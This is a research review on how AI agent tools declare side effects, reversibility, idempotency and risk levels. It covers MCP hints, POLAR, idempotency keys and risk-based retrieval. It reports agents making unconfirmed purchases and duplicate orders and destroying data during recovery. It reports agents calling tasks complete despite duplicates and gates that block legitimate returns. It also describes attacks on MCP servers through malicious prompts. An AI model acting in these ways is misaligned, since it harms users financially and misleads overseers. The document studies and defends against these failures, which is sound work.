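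| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money, with no way back | `book_flight` | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

"Destructive" is much broader here than in MCP. Sending an email counts, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients will have read it. Under this definition, unlike MCP's, `hold_seat` and `book_flight` get different labels.

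Each tool also has an idempotence flag, which is independent of its effect type. For example, moving a meeting and creating one are both writes, but only moving a meeting is idempotent.

The third part of the declaration is a footprint, which names the resources a call reads and writes. Footprints are patterns that depend on the arguments. In EffectWorld, `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning any event, while `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, meaning the event named in the call. For the travel company, `search_flights` would read `flight:*`, and `hold_seat` would read and write `flight:{flight_id}`. Two calls can interfere if one writes to a resource that the other reads or writes.

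With these declarations, a program can replay a recorded session and look for three kinds of mistake:

- a destructive call that the user didn't confirm
- a repeated write by a tool that isn't idempotent
- a write to something that the agent hadn't read first

Suppose an agent searches for flights, calls `hold_seat` twice with the same arguments, calls `book_flight`, and then changes the seat on a different booking, number 7. The program flags three of these calls without needing a person or language model to judge the session. It flags the second hold as a repeated write because `hold_seat` isn't idempotent, the purchase because no confirmation came before it, and the seat change because it writes to `booking:7`, which no earlier call read.

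Footprints also help with efficiency. If an agent reads the same calendar entry twice and nothing has written to it in between, the program can show that the second read was unnecessary. Kovalenko and Redchych used such comparisons to produce training examples.

The checks depend on accurate declarations. In EffectWorld the same people wrote the tools and declared their effects, so the declarations were very unlikely to be dishonest. If a real travel company declared `book_flight` as a read, the program would let every unconfirmed purchase through. The test for confirmation is also lenient. EffectWorld's simulated user agrees to any proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong item, and the program counts that as consent.

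### Whether training on effects carries over to new tools

Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned small language models on correct sessions from the office tools, mixed with public examples of tool use. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters:

| Test | Tasks | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks of familiar kinds | 498 | 53% | 99% |
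| Office tasks including new kinds, with distracting tools | 775 | 52% | 82% |
| The online shop, absent from training | 547 | 74% | 83% |

The trained model also used well under half as many output tokens as the original model on all three tests. On familiar office tasks, the original model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation, and training eliminated nearly all of them.

In the shop, however, training raised the number of unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds from 7 to 24. In tasks that involved buying an item, several trained versions of the model paid without confirmation about half the time or more. In one session, a trained model bought the item correctly after a confirmation, then ordered it twice more when the simulated user was dissatisfied with the wording of its answer. Unconfirmed calls also rose for the other three small models in the study, from 1 to 45,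 2 to 6 and 2 to 39.

The likely reason is that the models were given only the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. Only the checking program could read the effect types, so the models seem to have learned to ask before calling particular office tools and not before destructive calls in general.

The researchers therefore trained another version with each tool's effect type and idempotence written into its description. To discourage the model from relying on names, they also renamed the office tools in a third of the EffectWorld training sessions. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the original model had made only 7. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that renaming the tools in a third of the sessions was too little. Because they changed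 the descriptions and the names together, it isn't clear which change caused what little improvement there was.

### Whether models use hints they can see

Models of four billion parameters or fewer might be too small to use a label. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tested larger models, including two commercial ones, on an existing benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The benchmark includes conversations in which a model operates simulated services such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading account. Its official score depends on the final state and the results of the required calls, so a model can make needless calls without losing marks if both are correct. A model that stops to ask permission fails the turn because the scripted user never replies.

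The benchmark's 128 functions came with no information about their effects, so the researchers ran each function from many starting states and compared the state before and after. They classed 79 functions as reads and 49 as writes. If a second identical call changed nothing more, they recorded the function as idempotent. Surprisingly, `cancel_order` is idempotent because the second attempt fails harmlessly, but copying a file isn't. The method can detect only effects that the simulator models. The function for contacting customer support, for example, changes nothing in the simulation.

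Running the code couldn't settle which writes were destructive, so two people and two language models labelled the 49 write functions independently. They disagreed about 11, for example over whether overwriting a file amounts to deleting its contents and whether filing a support ticket counts as reaching other people. The researchers cautiously counted a function as destructive if any annotator had labelled it that way, which gave 24 destructive functions. Thousands of providers filling in a yes-or-no field would probably disagree too.

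CAREFUL-Bench replays logged conversations and counts, among other things, destructive calls that go beyond the reference solution. Penalising these calls and repeated writes changed the ranking at the top. In the basic category, Llama-xLAM-2-8B scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the official score (77.0% to 71.5%) but lower on the stricter one (62.5% to 69.0%). Many of the extra destructive calls came when the function the model needed was missing and it used a destructive one instead.

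For eight models, the researchers then added MCP-style hints to every function's description, much as a host would if it copied a server's annotations into the text that the model reads. The hints made no measurable difference to any of the eight. Average accuracy moved by less than two points for each model, and extra destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. These calls fell from 201 to 193 over 800 conversations for Claude Haiku 5.5, and rose from 366 to 464 for Falcon3-7B.

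The prompts didn't include an instruction to use the hints, and an explicit one might have worked better. But the evidence so far suggests that setting `destructiveHint: true` doesn't make a model more careful by itself, and that the hint has an effect only if the host's code acts on it.

Kovalenko and Redchych also replaced the silent user with one who answers questions. This raised Haiku's average score from 49.1% to 53.5%, mostly because Haiku could now find out what the user meant by asking. The models still very rarely asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, Haiku passed only 6 with the user's confirmation for every such call, and no other model passed more than one this way.

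That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the user in these conversations has usually already asked for the destructive action. Someone who has just said "delete the draft" may not want to be asked "are you sure?" The extra destructive calls are a better measure of carelessness, because nobody requested them.

### Preconditions written for the model

Providers can also write conditions as ordinary sentences in a tool's description. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied guidance on when a model should refuse to call a tool because the request looks like an attack. Of the 1,856 MCP tools they collected, 7% had any such guidance in their descriptions.

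A tool can be honestly described and still be vulnerable. In a taint-style vulnerability, input that an attacker can influence reaches a sensitive operation, such as a system command or a database query, without proper checks. For example, one MCP server offered a tool described as "Convert a webpage to markdown". An attacker could get a model to give it the address of a private page on the server's own network, and the tool would fetch that page.

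The researchers' system, SpellSmith, estimates such risks from a tool's name, description and schema, without reading its code. It then extends the description with the sensitive operation the tool can perform, the arguments that might carry an attacker's input, the likely type of vulnerability, and a policy on which requests to reject and what to check before a call. For the web page tool, the policy might be to refuse addresses on private networks.

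Shi, Fu and colleagues tested the descriptions on GPT-4o, now an old model, using 792 malicious prompts aimed at 130 tools with known vulnerabilities. They also tested a second safeguard, in which the model rechecks the user's intent and the proposed arguments before the call runs.

| Text added to the description | Successful attacks | Successful attacks when the model also reconsidered |
|---|---|---|
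| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| A general warning about this class of vulnerability | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| A specific warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| A specific warning about the vulnerability SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With SpellSmith's text in place, then, about 93% of attempts failed, compared with 43% without it. Descriptions clearly can change what a model does.

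In the third row, a warning about the wrong vulnerability worked nearly as well as one about the right vulnerability, and much better than an accurate general warning. If GPT-4o had been checking each request against the stated condition, a wrong condition should have helped far less. The text seems to have worked largely by making the model more cautious. A more cautious model may also refuse legitimate requests, but the test couldn't measure how often because all 792 prompts were malicious. Asking the model to reconsider, without changing the description, worked better than the best description alone, and a host can do that without the provider's help.

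It isn't obvious why these warnings had such a large effect when the hints in CAREFUL-Bench had none. The models and requests were different. Developers already train models to refuse attacks, so a warning may only have to trigger that habit. The wording probably matters too, because SpellSmith's policy contains explicit instructions, while `destructiveHint: true` is a fact about the tool from which the model has to work out what to do.

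On that reasoning, an instruction to call `book_flight` only after the traveller has agreed to the price should work better than a hint, but none of these experiments tested such an instruction in a tool's description on ordinary requests. The closest evidence comes from EffectWorld, where the system prompt told every model to confirm before any irreversible action. The original Qwen3-4B broke this rule in only 7 of 547 shop tasks. In the office, it asked before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email, although the rule covered both. A provider who can't accept such inconsistency has to check the condition in the server's code and refuse the call if the condition isn't met.

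## Declaring whether an action can be undone or safely repeated

In EffectWorld, a call counts as destructive if nobody can undo it. Many real actions are hard to classify this way. A traveller might be able to cancel one ticket for free within a day, another for a €60 fee, and a third not at all. If the travel company could declare only `reversibleHint: true` or `reversibleHint: false`, it would have to give two of these tickets the same value.

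### Five kinds of reversibility

A provider may need to distinguish at least five cases:

| Case | Meaning | Example from the travel company |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another call restores the earlier state | Switching a price alert on, then off |
| Undo within a limit | The caller can reverse the change only while some condition holds | A ticket with free cancellation for 24 hours |
| Compensation at a loss | A later action offsets the change but leaves a cost | A flexible ticket with a €60 cancellation fee |
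| Irreversible use | The call uses up something that no other call can bring back | A non-refundable ticket |
| Effect on outsiders | Somebody else has seen the change or acted on it | An itinerary emailed to a colleague |

A host could switch on the price alert without asking, remind the traveller before the 24 hours run out, show the €60 fee before the purchase, and require approval for the non-refundable ticket and the email.

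Whether a caller can safely repeat an action is a separate matter, and all four combinations occur:

| | Somebody can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Setting a seat preference to "window" | Deleting a passport scan that has no backup |
| Not idempotent | Holding a seat | Sending an email |

Deleting the scan twice leaves the same state as deleting it once, so the provider can truthfully set `idempotentHint: true`. A host that took this hint to mean low risk would approve a permanent deletion. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses "idempotent" differently, for actions that leave the world unchanged, which MCP calls read-only.

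### When an undo restores the earlier state

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone has recorded that state in full, the caller already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

The condition about authority means the same call can have different ratings for different callers. If an airline clerk can reinstate a cancelled booking but a traveller can't, then cancelling is restorable for the clerk and much riskier for the traveller's agent.

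Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions in a scale with five levels, each with a suggested policy:

| Level | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Act |
| R1 | The caller can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | A known further action compensates at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from a budget the user has approved |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
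| R4 | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit authorisation |

They also wrote a rule for translating MCP's hints into these levels. Read-only tools become R0 and all other open-world tools become R4. The remaining closed-world tools become R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they aren't. No combination of hints produces R2, because MCP has no hint for compensation. Under this rule, the travel company's `hold_seat` becomes R4, like `book_flight`, although a hold is free and lapses by itself.

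Waghmare and Sufi compared the rule with their own draft ratings for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. However, the draft ratings, which AI helped to write, are not a reliable standard. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches, and only 75 of the resulting 148 ratings matched the draft.

The experiments with real undo commands are more convincing. In one, an agent edited a file and somebody else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both edits. In another, an agent created a database table and somebody else added a row to it. Dropping the table deleted that row, but a before-and-after comparison would have shown a perfect recovery because the database was back in its exact original state.

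Some undo commands worked only under certain conditions. Git's documented way to undo a commit restored everything measured in ordinary cases, but lost the record of a merge if one was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari. All three lost text in a richer editor. No single value of a reversibility flag is therefore correct for a "close tab" tool, so its provider would have to declare what the undo restores and under which conditions.

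### POLAR's reversibility score

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a way to undo a call before letting it run. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down one or more of five relations, each with its own score:

| Relation | Meaning | Score for an undo step |
|---|---|---|
| `inverse_of` | Another tool exactly undoes this one | *w* |
| `bounded_reversibility` | The change is reversible while a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
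| `compensates` | Another tool partly undoes this one, at a loss | *w* × (1 − *loss*) |
| `irreversibly_consumes` | The tool uses up something for good | 0 |
| `external_side_effect` | The effect reaches somebody outside the system | 0 |

The weight *w* is the person's confidence in the relation, up to 1. The loss ranges from 0 to just under 1 and represents costs such as a cancellation fee.

When an agent proposes a change, POLAR works backwards from the most recent call, finds an undo step for each call, and checks any conditions against the current state of the database. The score of the whole undo sequence is the score of its weakest step:

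```
score(sequence) = minimum of score(step) over all steps
```

The version of POLAR that Kang and colleagues tested blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete undo sequence.

Suppose an agent wants to buy a flexible ticket and add a suitcase. Undoing this takes two steps. The traveller can remove the suitcase until check-in, which hasn't opened yet. This relation has a weight of 0.95, so the step scores 0.95. Cancelling the ticket has a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. POLAR takes the lower score, 0.72, and blocks the purchase because it is below 0.80. With the same weight, the loss would have to be about 0.11 or less for the purchase to pass.

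Taking the minimum makes sense for a step that nobody can undo, since easy steps elsewhere don't make up for it. But the minimum doesn't reflect losses that add up across steps, so ten cancellations that each score 0.81 would pass, however large their combined fees. POLAR does add up losses, but uses the total only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed. The score also combines uncertainty with the size of the loss, so a certain loss of a fifth and a free undo that the annotator is 80% sure about both score 0.8.

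Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each pairing of model and domain, with and without the gate. The table gives the change in mean reward, the benchmark's score for completing tasks:

| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecoms |
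|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

Mean reward rose in 8 of the 18 pairs, but it fell in 5 of the 6 pairs with the two strongest models. The largest losses were in retail. Customers have good reasons to request returns and exchanges, but POLAR often blocked these actions because they affect people outside the system.

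Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding undo steps. In a separate set of runs with Qwen3-8B, one version of POLAR could use only exact inverses. The airline annotations contain none, so this version refused nearly every change. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may do better when something stops it from changing bookings.

Reward also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, or checked whether the customer had asked for them. A traveller who knowingly buys a cheap non-refundable ticket wants an irreversible action, and a gate based only on reversibility will block it. The score seems better suited to deciding when to ask the traveller. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks, but their surviving records were too incomplete to compare it with the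 others.

### When a call succeeds and the task still fails

POLAR assumes that the host knows which calls have taken effect. Networks don't always allow that. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, show how an agent can pay an invoice twice although every component works as designed:

1. The agent calls `pay_invoice`.
2. The provider takes the payment.
3. The provider's acknowledgement gets lost, and the agent sees only a timeout.
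4. The agent calls `pay_invoice` again.
5. The provider takes a second payment.

At step 3, the agent can't tell whether the acknowledgement was lost or the request never arrived. If it assumes the payment went through, it may report the order as complete when the invoice is unpaid. If it requests a refund to be safe, it may get money back for a payment it never made.

These are the first three entries in their catalogue of eight anomalies, which also gives what the tool would have to provide to exclude each one in general:

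| Anomaly | What goes wrong | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended action takes effect twice | A way to recognise repeats, such as a key for each action |
| Missing effect | The task ends as complete without a required effect | A reliable status check, and a joint commit if several tools are involved |
| Orphaned compensation | The caller compensates without knowing whether the original call ran | A status check first, or a refund tool that makes the check itself |
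| Residue | An abandoned task leaves an effect behind | A declared way to compensate, or a provisional version of the action |
| Premature effect | An effect goes out before the task is settled and may not survive | A quote, a dry run or a hold that expires |
| Contaminated effect | A surviving action relied on one that the agent later cancelled | Stable identifiers that let the caller track dependencies |
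| Conflicting effects | Two agents change the same thing and the result depends on the order | Declared rules about order, or a mediator that imposes one |
| Phantom compensation | The caller undoes an effect, but an outsider has already reacted | Control over who sees the effect and when |

In their example of residue, an agent is booking a trip with a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost €1,600, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. It can't get a refund for the flight, and the traveller loses €900.

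A read-only quote from each provider would have prevented this, because the agent could have added up the prices before buying anything. Holds would have worked too, because the agent could have held the flight and the hotel, checked the total, and then bought both or let the holds lapse. If the hotel was refundable but the flight wasn't, even declaring that difference accurately would have helped, because the agent could have booked the hotel first and left the irreversible purchase until last.

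MCP's annotations can't fully express any of the eight requirements. `idempotentHint` comes closest, because it can declare that a call is safe to repeat. But if a tool isn't idempotent, the hint provides no key that the server could use to recognise a repeated call. No hints cover checking a call's status, compensating for it, making it provisional or controlling who sees its effects. A provider can add such features through the tool's input schema and describe them in prose, but a host or model then has to learn how each tool implements them. Trofimov and Novikov also surveyed how providers use the four hints, and found that many tools have none.

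MCP's tasks feature partly provides a way to check an action's status. The server returns a handle for a long-running job, and the host uses it to poll for the outcome. If the connection fails before the handle arrives, the host still can't check the outcome. The July 2026 revision moved tasks from the core protocol to an optional extension. The MCP project said production use had shown that the feature needed too much redesign to stay in the core.

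The same revision removed the ability to resume a broken response stream. According to Model Context Protocol, the host must now resend the lost request under a new ID, so the server can't use the ID to recognise a repeat. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to treat a closed stream as a cancellation, but only recommends that they stop work. It doesn't require them to reverse anything already done. If the connection breaks just after the airline issues a ticket, the second `book_flight` request can look like a new purchase.

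Every booking needs a `hold_id`, so the travel company can prevent a double charge simply by accepting each hold only once. The second request would then fail without charging the card. Returning the original ticket would be better still, because the agent would learn that the first attempt worked.

### Four limits on what a caller can guarantee

A host can add many safeguards itself. Some runtimes, for example, delay effects until the task is settled. But Trofimov and Novikov argue that a host cannot solve four problems without support from the tool or a shared intermediary. They derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later work.

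If the provider offers no way to find out whether a call took effect, the host can't always finish the task and also avoid errors. Repeating the call may duplicate its effect, while assuming it succeeded may leave the effect missing. Trying to undo the call may refund a charge that was never made, and abandoning the task may leave the effects of earlier steps in place. The host can keep waiting, but then the task stays unfinished.

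When two agents make irreversible changes to the same thing and the order matters, a program has no general way to repair the result, because it can't undo the changes and reapply them in a sensible order. Something has to set the order before the agents act.

Compensation also can't undo an outsider's reaction. If a company sends a supplier an offer and then withdraws it, the supplier may already have bought materials. The company can only control when the supplier first sees the offer.

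A host can't make irreversible calls to several providers succeed or fail together. If it crashes after buying a non-refundable flight but before booking a non-refundable hotel, the traveller has a flight and no hotel. To prevent this, both providers would have to support a two-stage purchase, in which each confirms that it can complete the sale before either does. Placing holds on both bookings first helps, but one hold can expire while the host is paying for the other booking.

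### Idempotency keys and duplicate writes

An idempotency key is a unique string that the caller creates for each intended action and sends with every attempt. The server performs the action at most once per key and answers any repeat with the original result. A second `pay_invoice` call with the same key returns the first receipt and takes no more money.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate writes with and without keys. Li built LIMBO, a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and made selected calls fail in controlled ways. A hidden ledger recorded every effect. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs, and the instructions normally asked the agent to perform every action exactly once. These are the results for the six frontier models when few of the tools accepted keys:

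| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the server reported a failure | An error | 8% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

The percentages apply only to runs in which Li caused that fault, so they don't show how often agents duplicate writes in ordinary use. After a timeout, the frontier models usually checked whether the write had gone through before trying again, but this failed when the original request was still on its way. The check found nothing, the agent sent the write again, and both copies took effect. GPT-6 Astra did best on these late writes but still duplicated 25% of them. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw no error that would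 prompt it to check.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late writes. Suppose a write times out. In one case the request never runs, and in another it runs after a delay *δ*. Changes take a further time *λ* to become visible. An agent that always finishes the task in the first case must resend the write within some time *T*. If *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*, the agent has seen the same things in both cases by time *T*, so it also resends the write in the second case and causes a duplicate.

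The proof doesn't apply if the provider guarantees a maximum delay, because the agent can wait that long, allow for *λ*, and then check. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. With delays that varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited up to an hour did so in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When every write accepted a key, agents did so in 92% of runs under the same varying delays, taking about one minute.

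Across four models and all the faults tested, offering keys on every write reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, without an extra program to do it. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry. None of the 432 retries of late writes that reused the original key produced a duplicate.

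An out-of-date status check can lead to more duplicate writes than having no check at all. Frontier models duplicated 13% of the affected writes when a tool offered no way to check, but about 30% when it did. They usually asked a human operator when they had no check, but trusted the result when they had one. The simulated operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes, which favoured the agents that asked.

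In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the user may not hear about the duplicate. Automatic retries by the host reduced the share of runs in which each effect happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because they repeated writes before the model could check anything.

Li recommends that MCP add a standard argument for idempotency keys, a declared status operation for every write, and documented limits on delays. The travel company could already declare all three in `_meta`, along with the terms for cancelling a flexible ticket. The field names here are invented:

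```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/recovery": {
    "keyArgument": "request_key",
    "statusTool": "get_booking_status",
    "maxDelaySeconds": 120,
    "undo": {
      "tool": "cancel_booking",
      "availableForHours": 24,
      "maxFeeEuros": 60
    }
  }
}
```

A host that understood these fields could create the key itself and reuse it for every attempt, so the model could not change it. It could also show the traveller the fee and deadline before the purchase. The key would protect the traveller only if the company's server rejected repeat requests.

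### Recovery after partial execution

Li's artificial failures each affected a chosen call, but agents that write code also cause failures themselves. A script might add a product to a basket, save an address, and then crash while placing the order. The agent often rewrites the script and runs all of it again, even though the first two changes have already happened.

Trofimov and Novikov's *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (November 2026) measures the damage in recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, email, payment and other applications. The researchers sampled 200 scripts that had failed after at least one write and replayed them to compare the databases before and after. The comparison showed partial execution in 145 cases, 143 of which had a clear outcome. In 30 of those 143, the agent then did something harmful that was still in place at the end of the run. After weighting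 the sample to match all the recorded failures, they estimate a rate of 24.6% (95% interval: 15.6% to 34.4%).

Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 duplicated an effect, 4 destroyed existing data and 6 made a wrong new change. One model emptied shopping baskets that had existed before the run and ordered products nobody had requested. Some of these may be planning mistakes that the agent would have made without the crash. A simple detector for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications in the wider sample but only 41% of all the harm.

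The researchers also tried idempotency keys in 17 of the cases, using GPT-OSS-20B. Six continuations were harmful without keys and five with server-enforced keys, which is no detectable improvement. When the model rewrote its code, it often gave the same operation a new key, so the server treated the repeat as a new action. Li's agents mostly kept their keys, but they were retrying single calls and most ran on stronger models.

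A host could instead derive the key from the tool's name and arguments. On the recorded runs, such a key would have caught all the harm in 14 to 18 of those 30 cases, depending on how strictly the host compared arguments. But the host would also have treated legitimate writes as repeats in 30 runs. For example, an agent that clears its basket after a rejected order may need to add the same product again.

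The 24.6% rate is probably weak evidence about the best current agents. Most of the confirmed cases involved the shopping application, more than half came from GPT-OSS-20B, and only 9 of the 200 sampled scripts came from models released in 2026. But the limit on keys applies to any model, because when an agent orders the wrong product for the first time, a key has no earlier call to match. Trofimov and Novikov therefore recommend restricting what an agent may change while it recovers, and comparing the final state with what the user requested.

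## Assigning risk levels to tools, calls and sessions

A tool that only reads medical records leaves nothing to undo, so it is at the bottom of Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility scale, but a leak of those records could do far more harm than a wasted plane ticket. Some researchers therefore grade tools by overall risk, which combines reversibility with factors such as how much a mistake could affect and how private the data is.

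### Two scales

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, use five levels based on the scope of a tool's impact, the reversibility of its actions and the sensitivity of its data. The examples here come from the travel company:

| Level | Definition | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Safe | Only reads, with no side effects or sensitive access | `search_flights` |
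| L2 Low | Minor reversible actions, or access to personal data that isn't sensitive | `hold_seat` |
| L3 Medium | Access to sensitive data, or lasting changes | Looking up a saved passport number |
| L4 High | Irreversible actions, security controls or system-level permissions | `book_flight` |
| L5 Critical | Large-scale harm, intrusion into systems or severe loss of privacy | Exporting every customer's passport number |

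*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial system that manages work orders for chains of shops. Each of its 85 tools has a mode and a risk level of low, medium, high or critical. The mode is `read` for tools with no side effects, `write` for tools that change things within the caller's own area, and `commit` for tools whose effects are irreversible or reach beyond that area, such as publishing something to every shop.

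A tool's risk level may largely duplicate its mode. The system has 45 read, 24 write and 16 commit tools, and it rates 44 tools low risk, 24 medium, 17 high and none critical. These totals suggest that whoever chose the levels mostly rated read tools low, write tools medium and commit tools high, though they don't prove that the fields match for each tool.

### How reliable the five-level labels are

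A host with thousands of tools can't show them all to the model, so it retrieves a handful that seem relevant to the task. To keep risky tools off that list when the task doesn't need them, Li and colleagues labelled 6,108 tools from two public collections, UltraTool and Seal-Tools.

Claude Code, Codex and Qwen each rated a tool's risk from 1 to 5 based on its name and description. If the ratings were at most one level apart, the researchers used the median. Otherwise, they reviewed the tool themselves. All three ratings matched for 84% of the tools in Seal-Tools but only 46% of those in UltraTool, whose descriptions are vaguer. For 17% of the UltraTool tools, the ratings were at least two levels apart.

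A human researcher then labelled a random sample of 150 tools without seeing the existing labels. The two sets matched exactly for 60% of the tools and to within one level for 77%. However, about 62% of all the final labels are L1, so marking every tool as safe would have matched them about as often. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.362, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The labels contain some information, but they aren't reliable enough for a host to base a strict rule on them.

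The larger disagreements mostly concerned tools whose descriptions didn't make clear how much personal, financial or health data they could access. The human chose the higher level in such cases. A better annotator wouldn't help much, because the descriptions leave out this information.

### What the labels gained and cost in retrieval

Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict a tool's risk from its description, and subtracted the prediction from the tool's relevance score:

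```
score = relevance(query, tool) − λ × risk(tool)
```

A larger λ pushes risky tools further down the list. The strictest version also applies a rule filter, which normally allows at most one tool of level 3 or above among the five that the model sees. These are the results for UltraTool:

| Version | Ranking quality (0 to 1) | Share of listed tools at L3 or above | Tasks needing such a tool where the list included one |
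|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.558 | 18.8% | 66.0% |
| With the risk score | 0.551 | 13.8% | 50.6% |
| With scores also shared among related tools | 0.562 | 14.5% | 48.9% |
| With the rule filter too | 0.522 | 7.3% | 39.7% |

The risk score removed about a quarter of the higher-risk tools with almost no loss of ranking quality. However, when a task needed a higher-risk tool, the full system left every suitable one off the list 60% of the time, compared with 34% for relevance alone. In one example, submitting an investment, the filtered list kept only one of the four required tools.

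The benefit was also smallest on tasks that needed no higher-risk tool, where removing such tools would have done no harm. On those tasks, the full system cut their share of the places from 2.6% to 1.0%. Most of the reduction came from tasks that did need a higher-risk tool.

None of the tools ran in these experiments, so the figures measure which tools an agent could have called, not how much harm it would have done. Hiding a tool can also backfire. In CAREFUL-Bench, models that lacked the function they needed often used a destructive one instead.

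### When the arguments determine the risk

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels ignore a call's arguments and the environment in which it runs. For some tools, these affect the risk more than anything in the definition does. A database tool that accepts any SQL command can count the rows in a table or delete the table, and a shell tool can list files or erase them. A host will prompt the user about every harmless call if the provider labels such a tool for its worst use, but may let a deletion through if the label reflects the tool's usual use.

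Pan and Hou's system deals with this by recalculating the level for every call:

```
final level = base level + adjustments, kept between 0 and 3
(low = 0, medium = 1, high = 2, critical = 3)
```

The system raises a call's risk by one level for each of five conditions it meets: it affects more than 10 records, handles more than 5 items in a batch, crosses from one brand to another, overwrites published content, or cannot be undone. It lowers the risk by one level if the call affects a single record, and by another if the call stays within the caller's own shop. Calls whose final level is high or critical wait for approval.

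Creating a maintenance ticket has a base risk level of low. When a manager creates 50 tickets for one shop, two additions and one subtraction raise the level to medium, and the call runs immediately. If the 50 tickets cover several shops, the subtraction no longer applies, so the level rises to high and somebody has to approve the batch.

Adding up the conditions can also give poor results, because limited scope can cancel out the increase for an irreversible action even though it only makes the loss smaller. Suppose a tool with a base level of high permanently deletes one record in the manager's own shop. The level rises by one because the deletion can't be undone, then falls by two because it affects only one record in one shop. The call ends up at medium and needs no approval unless the developers have also set the tool's separate `approval_required` flag.

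Over four weeks, users' agents made 1,247 write and commit calls, and Pan and Hou count 23 needless escalations, or 1.84% of calls. Most calls never escalated, so this percentage understates the share of escalations that were needless. If their average escalation rate of 18.3% applies to these calls, about one escalation in ten was needless, which is still quite good. The count doesn't include dangerous calls that the rules failed to escalate.

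### Asking the server before the call

Pan and Hou's company controls both the tools and the checks. In MCP, the host and the server usually belong to different companies, and the host has only the static annotations. *SEP-1862* (2025), by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums), proposes a request named `tools/resolve` to address this. The host sends the tool's name and intended arguments, and the server returns the tool's definition with annotations for those arguments.

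Suppose the travel company has a `manage_booking` tool that can view, change or cancel a booking. Its static annotations have to cover cancellation, so they describe it as destructive. Before a call that only views a booking, the host could send this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": {
    "name": "manage_booking",
    "arguments": { "action": "view", "booking_id": "7" }
  }
}
```

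The server would return `readOnlyHint: true`, and the host could skip the dialog. If the server doesn't support the request, the host uses the static annotations. A host that wasn't going to ask the user anyway doesn't need to send the request.

This works well when an argument such as `action` has a few known values. It is much harder for a shell tool, because the server would have to work out what an arbitrary script does before running it. The check also sends the arguments to the server before the user has approved anything. If the provider is dishonest, any private data in the arguments has already leaked by the time the dialog appears.

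SEP-1862 became a draft in February 2026, but the maintainers had still not accepted it by late November. The next version of the Model Context Protocol specification is due on 30 March 2027, and every proposal in it must be final and merged two and a half months earlier. The protocol's roadmap does not list tool resolution as a priority, so SEP-1862 will probably miss the March release.

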